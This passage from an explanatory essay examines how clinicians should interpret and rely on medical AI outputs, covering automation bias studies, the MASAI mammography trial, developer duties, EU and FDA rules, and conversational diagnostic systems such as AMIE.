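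So the same doctor can give an output too little weight in general and still over-rely on it by counting the shadow twice. Babushkina and Votsis's warning could make the underuse worse, since a doctor who believes that the score gives no information about probability has good reason to discount it. The experiment supports them on the double counting, because a doctor can't allow for the overlap unless she knows something about what the system responds to.

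Other clinicians trust the machine too much. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studies automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine even when it is wrong. Some clinicians in the experiment saw all of a system's predictions, while others saw only some. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led to more missed diagnoses. The experimenters had rescaled the displayed numbers so that the system's cut-off for disease always appeared at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, which would have confused anyone who read them as probabilities.

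Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol have since called for a clear separation of roles between AI systems and radiologists. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar said when the Radiological Society of North America announced their editorial (RSNA, 2025).

### A trial in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested an arrangement that goes some way in that direction. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group without AI. In the AI group, a commercial system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts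 interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains. The radiologists also used the system to help detect cancers.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
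| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This narrowly met the researchers' goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so they do not show that AI prevents these cancers, despite the AusDoc headline. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload.

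The trial is good evidence for Durán and Jongsma. Screening with an opaque system found a larger share of the cancers without more false alarms, and the case for using it depends on those results, regardless of what the radiologists understood about neural networks. The trial did not compare radiologists who understood the system well with radiologists who didn't, so better understanding might have improved the results further. It also shows that a demand for guarantees would rule out screening without AI, since pairs of radiologists working without it missed about a quarter of the cancers.

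The trial is also compatible with Babushkina and Votsis's conclusion. A score of 10 was not a diagnosis, and at least one radiologist read every image. But the score alone determined whether a woman's mammogram got a second reader. That is a serious decision for most medical purposes, and the trial justifies basing it on the score. An output that can't support a diagnosis may still be enough to support a decision about who looks at the image next.

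### When doctor and system disagree

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, examine three policies for when the doctor and the system disagree: the doctor defers, the doctor overrules the system, or a second human gives an opinion. They find shortcomings in all three. In their view, the right response depends on the kind of disagreement and the system's role, and a disagreement can be a source of knowledge.

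The cases above support this. If a network gives a high score for a collapsed lung and the radiologist sees a healthy lung with a drain beside it, the score probably reflects the drain. If she sees no drain and nothing else that could explain the score, and the system has tested well in her own hospital, she should look again or order another scan. The doctors who disagree about antibiotics for the premature baby already accept the same prediction, so another reading of the data wouldn't help them. They need to discuss with the parents which risk is worse.

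## What the paper asks of developers and of explanations

A doctor can't judge whether a high score reflects a collapsed lung or the drain beside it without information about the network that only its developers have. Babushkina and Votsis end their paper by dividing the responsibility, pairing each duty of the clinician with a duty for the people who develop and market the system.

| Clinician | Developers and marketers |
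|---|---|
| Understand how the system arrives at its outputs | Describe the process realistically, without deceiving users about what the system can do |
| Know the limits of this particular system | Supply a manual covering the model, its training data and the cases it suits |
| Set the output beside other diagnostic evidence | Warn users that this is necessary |

The first pair follows from their complaint about words like "learning". They consider it a fundamental mistake to believe that the machine can recognise things from sensory input, so a brochure claiming that a system "recognises pneumonia" would breach the developers' duty. The second pair concerns the individual product. A doctor could understand neural networks in general and still not know that a particular one was trained without X-rays of children. The third pair rests on their view that a diagnosis requires some understanding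 of causes, which the system's output doesn't provide.

It matters that the duties come in pairs. In her paper on diagnostic mistakes, Babushkina says that a user who applies a network to patients unlike those in its training data is misapplying it. That is fair to doctors only if someone has told them which patients the training data covered. Babushkina compares this to medicines, which come with a maximum dose because someone first worked out what an overdose does.

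The first duty is the hardest to defend in full. A doctor in Indiana using the network that Zech and colleagues trained elsewhere would have gained more from seeing its test results there than from a lesson on network weights. The lesson would also be wrong if developers repeated the paper's claim that a score gives no information about probability.

### Explaining a system and explaining one output

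Babushkina and Votsis want developers to provide a meta-explanation, an account of what kind of process produces a system's outputs and how to read them. At a minimum, it should distinguish the machine's process from human activities with similar names. It would be the same for every patient.

Most explanation tools for medical images explain one output at a time. Heat maps, a common kind, colour the parts of an X-ray that most affected the score. They can expose an error that nobody writing a manual could have predicted. But a doctor can't learn from a heat map how common pneumonia was in the training data, or whether the 85% score was calibrated.

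Doctors can also misread heat maps. Suppose the bright patch covers the lower left lung, and the doctor sees a shadow there that looks like an infection. She may assume that the network responded to the infection, when it actually responded to a wire lying across the same area. A meta-explanation should make clear that the colours show where the score was sensitive to the image, and that the medical interpretation is her own.

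The following manual entry for a pneumonia classifier shows what the second duty might involve. The product and all the details are invented.

| Heading | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Training images | 60,000 chest X-rays from 2019 to 2024, from two city hospitals and one rural hospital |
| Patients | Adults aged 18 to 94, with a median age of 61 |
| Labels | Two radiologists read each image without the patient's notes, and a third settled disagreements. "Pneumonia" means that the image looked like pneumonia to them. |
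| Share labelled pneumonia | 12% |
| Excluded uses | Children; images from portable scanners; patients with a chest drain; any decision about treatment without other evidence |
| How to read "85%" | In tests on new patients at the same hospitals, 85 of every 100 images with this score had the pneumonia label. If the share at your clinic is 4% and nothing else differs, expect about 63. |

Almost none of this is about how the network works internally. The line about labels may be the most important, because it shows that the 85% is how often radiologists would call such an image pneumonia, and some of those patients will have had something else. The last line gives a frequency, whereas Babushkina and Votsis would give a degree of possibility.

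The paper does not specify how much of such a manual a busy clinician must know, how the screen should display the output, or who checks compliance. Regulators have begun to address the last question.

### The European and American rules

The EU's AI Act covers many of the paper's recommendations for developers. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, a year before the paper appeared, so the overlap isn't evidence that the paper influenced it.

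Article 13 requires high-risk systems to come with instructions for use. According to the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Information about the training data is required only "when appropriate", and information that helps users interpret the output only "where applicable". Clearly, a system that displays percentages needs information on interpreting them, but the article doesn't specify what that information must include. A manufacturer might comply by stating only that higher scores mean greater suspicion, without giving the share of pneumonia cases.

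Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* analyses how unevenly the act divides responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers, the organisations, such as hospitals, that use the systems. Article 26 contains the deployers' main obligations. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, they must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

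The clinician's third duty is to look for other evidence before acting on a score. Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires this of doctors, but Article 14 has a similar rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

The high-risk rules do not yet apply to medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that an amending regulation was published on 24 July 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 August 2028 as the starting date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The law firm Reed Smith confirms that these products include medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) cites a lack of technical standards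 as one reason for the postponement. Systems that meet those standards are presumed to comply with the act, but by October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had been published.

Even the 2028 date is uncertain for medical devices, because the EU is also revising its law on them. *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the TÜV association, which represents German testing and certification companies, warned that this reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal of December 2025, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). EU device law already requires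 instructions for use, so manufacturers have some duties whatever happens.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in January 2025. It recommends that labelling describe the model's inputs, outputs, development data, performance and known limitations. It also includes a sample "model card", a short standard summary much like the invented entry above. This is closer to what Babushkina and Votsis want a manual to contain than the wording of Article 13. But FDA guidance only makes recommendations, which manufacturers can meet in other ways.

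### Whether explanations help

In *CheXplain* (2020), an early study of what physicians want to know, Xie, Chen and colleagues surveyed 39 physicians who send patients for X-rays and 38 radiologists. A third of the referring physicians expressed trust in a hypothetical "AI radiologist", while 38 of the 39 were likely to trust a human one. They often wanted support from outside the image, such as the patient's earlier scans, more than an account of how the system had reached its result. Xie and colleagues call this support justification.

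Xie and colleagues then designed an interface with three physicians, using results from the CheXpert network. One of the three, a radiologist, was puzzled by the percentages and asked, "Why AI is only 90% sure, why is it not 100% sure?" The radiologist was treating 90% as a degree of confidence that fell short for some reason the system could give. The designers responded by showing other X-rays with the same finding, arranged by score, so that a physician could compare an 80% with a 100%. This is a sensible way to display a score, but it shows only how the X-rays compare in appearance, not how often the finding is present at a given score.

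Six people, two of them medical students, tested the finished version. At first, five could not explain why the system had reached its results. Afterwards, all six said it had compared the X-ray with normal and abnormal images and with the patient's earlier ones. Xie and colleagues counted this as an improvement, although they noted that two participants wrongly believed the system had analysed the earlier scans. The network had scored a single X-ray with fixed weights. The comparison images were part of the interface, and much of the other explanatory material came from clinical reports or a radiologist. The participants were therefore left with a clearer but partly false explanation, which the first duty Babushkina and Votsis set out is meant to prevent.

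The physicians in the study asked for an "urgent" mode that showed only the most important findings, and Xie and colleagues warn that explaining too much of the technology can get in the way of the clinical question. Doctors could therefore meet a duty to understand the process more easily in training, when no patient is waiting. The screen could then show only the excluded uses and the meaning of the score.

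In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) describe a much larger experiment, which tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a biased model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause. They did two cases without AI and six with it. In three of the six, the model was deliberately biased, for example towards pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

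| | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have made no difference and certainly didn't solve the problem. This supports Babushkina and Votsis's view that explaining single outputs is not enough, but it doesn't show that a meta-explanation would have done better. A manual that reported results by age group might have exposed the bias towards pneumonia in older patients, but a manual that only described how neural networks work in general would not have exposed it.

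A more recent trial comes closer to testing general knowledge about AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

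Twenty hours of training is far more than most clinicians are likely to get, and it did not stop these doctors from being misled. Both groups had the training, though, so untrained doctors might have done even worse. A duty to understand the system is a weak safeguard by itself. The third duty may be a stronger one if the hospital builds it into the procedure, for instance by having doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the machine's.

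### Systems that take a history

Babushkina and Votsis confined their argument to image classifiers, but newer systems can interview the patient. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE, a Google language model that asks questions by text and then lists possible diagnoses. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care doctors, without being told which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', and specialist physicians rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. AMIE did about as well when it worked from the doctors' conversations as from its own, which suggests that its advantage lay more in interpreting the answers than in asking better questions.

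The first duty needs rewriting for such a system, because the terms "label", "data-carrier" and "pattern" do not describe a program that produces its answer one word at a time and can ask about a cough. If it writes "85% likely to be pneumonia", the number is part of the generated text, and developers would have to test separately whether such written numbers are calibrated. The system can also give reasons in fluent medical language. These are useful to a doctor who checks them against the patient, but they come from the same process as the diagnosis and need not identify what determined it.

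That gap matters in American law. Software that analyses medical images counts as a device, but other software that advises health professionals can fall outside device regulation if, among other conditions, the professionals can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. A language model's written reasons look like such a basis, but they are one only if the doctor can use them and the patient's record to confirm the diagnosis without having to trust the model on any step.

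The second duty also applies to language models, but the manual would have to rely on test results. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, so there may be no list of source hospitals and no meaningful "share of pneumonia cases". The manual would also have to specify the version, languages and kinds of patient tested. For AMIE, it would have to disclose that the patients in this study were actors and that the consultations took place by text chat, which was unfamiliar to the doctors and probably put them at a disadvantage.

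The third duty carries over almost unchanged, but it becomes harder to fulfil. A doctor can add a fever to an X-ray score as separate evidence. If a language model has taken the patient's history, however, its output already takes the fever into account, so adding it again would count it twice. To avoid this, she needs a record of everything the patient told the system, and evidence the system didn't have, such as her own examination or a new test.
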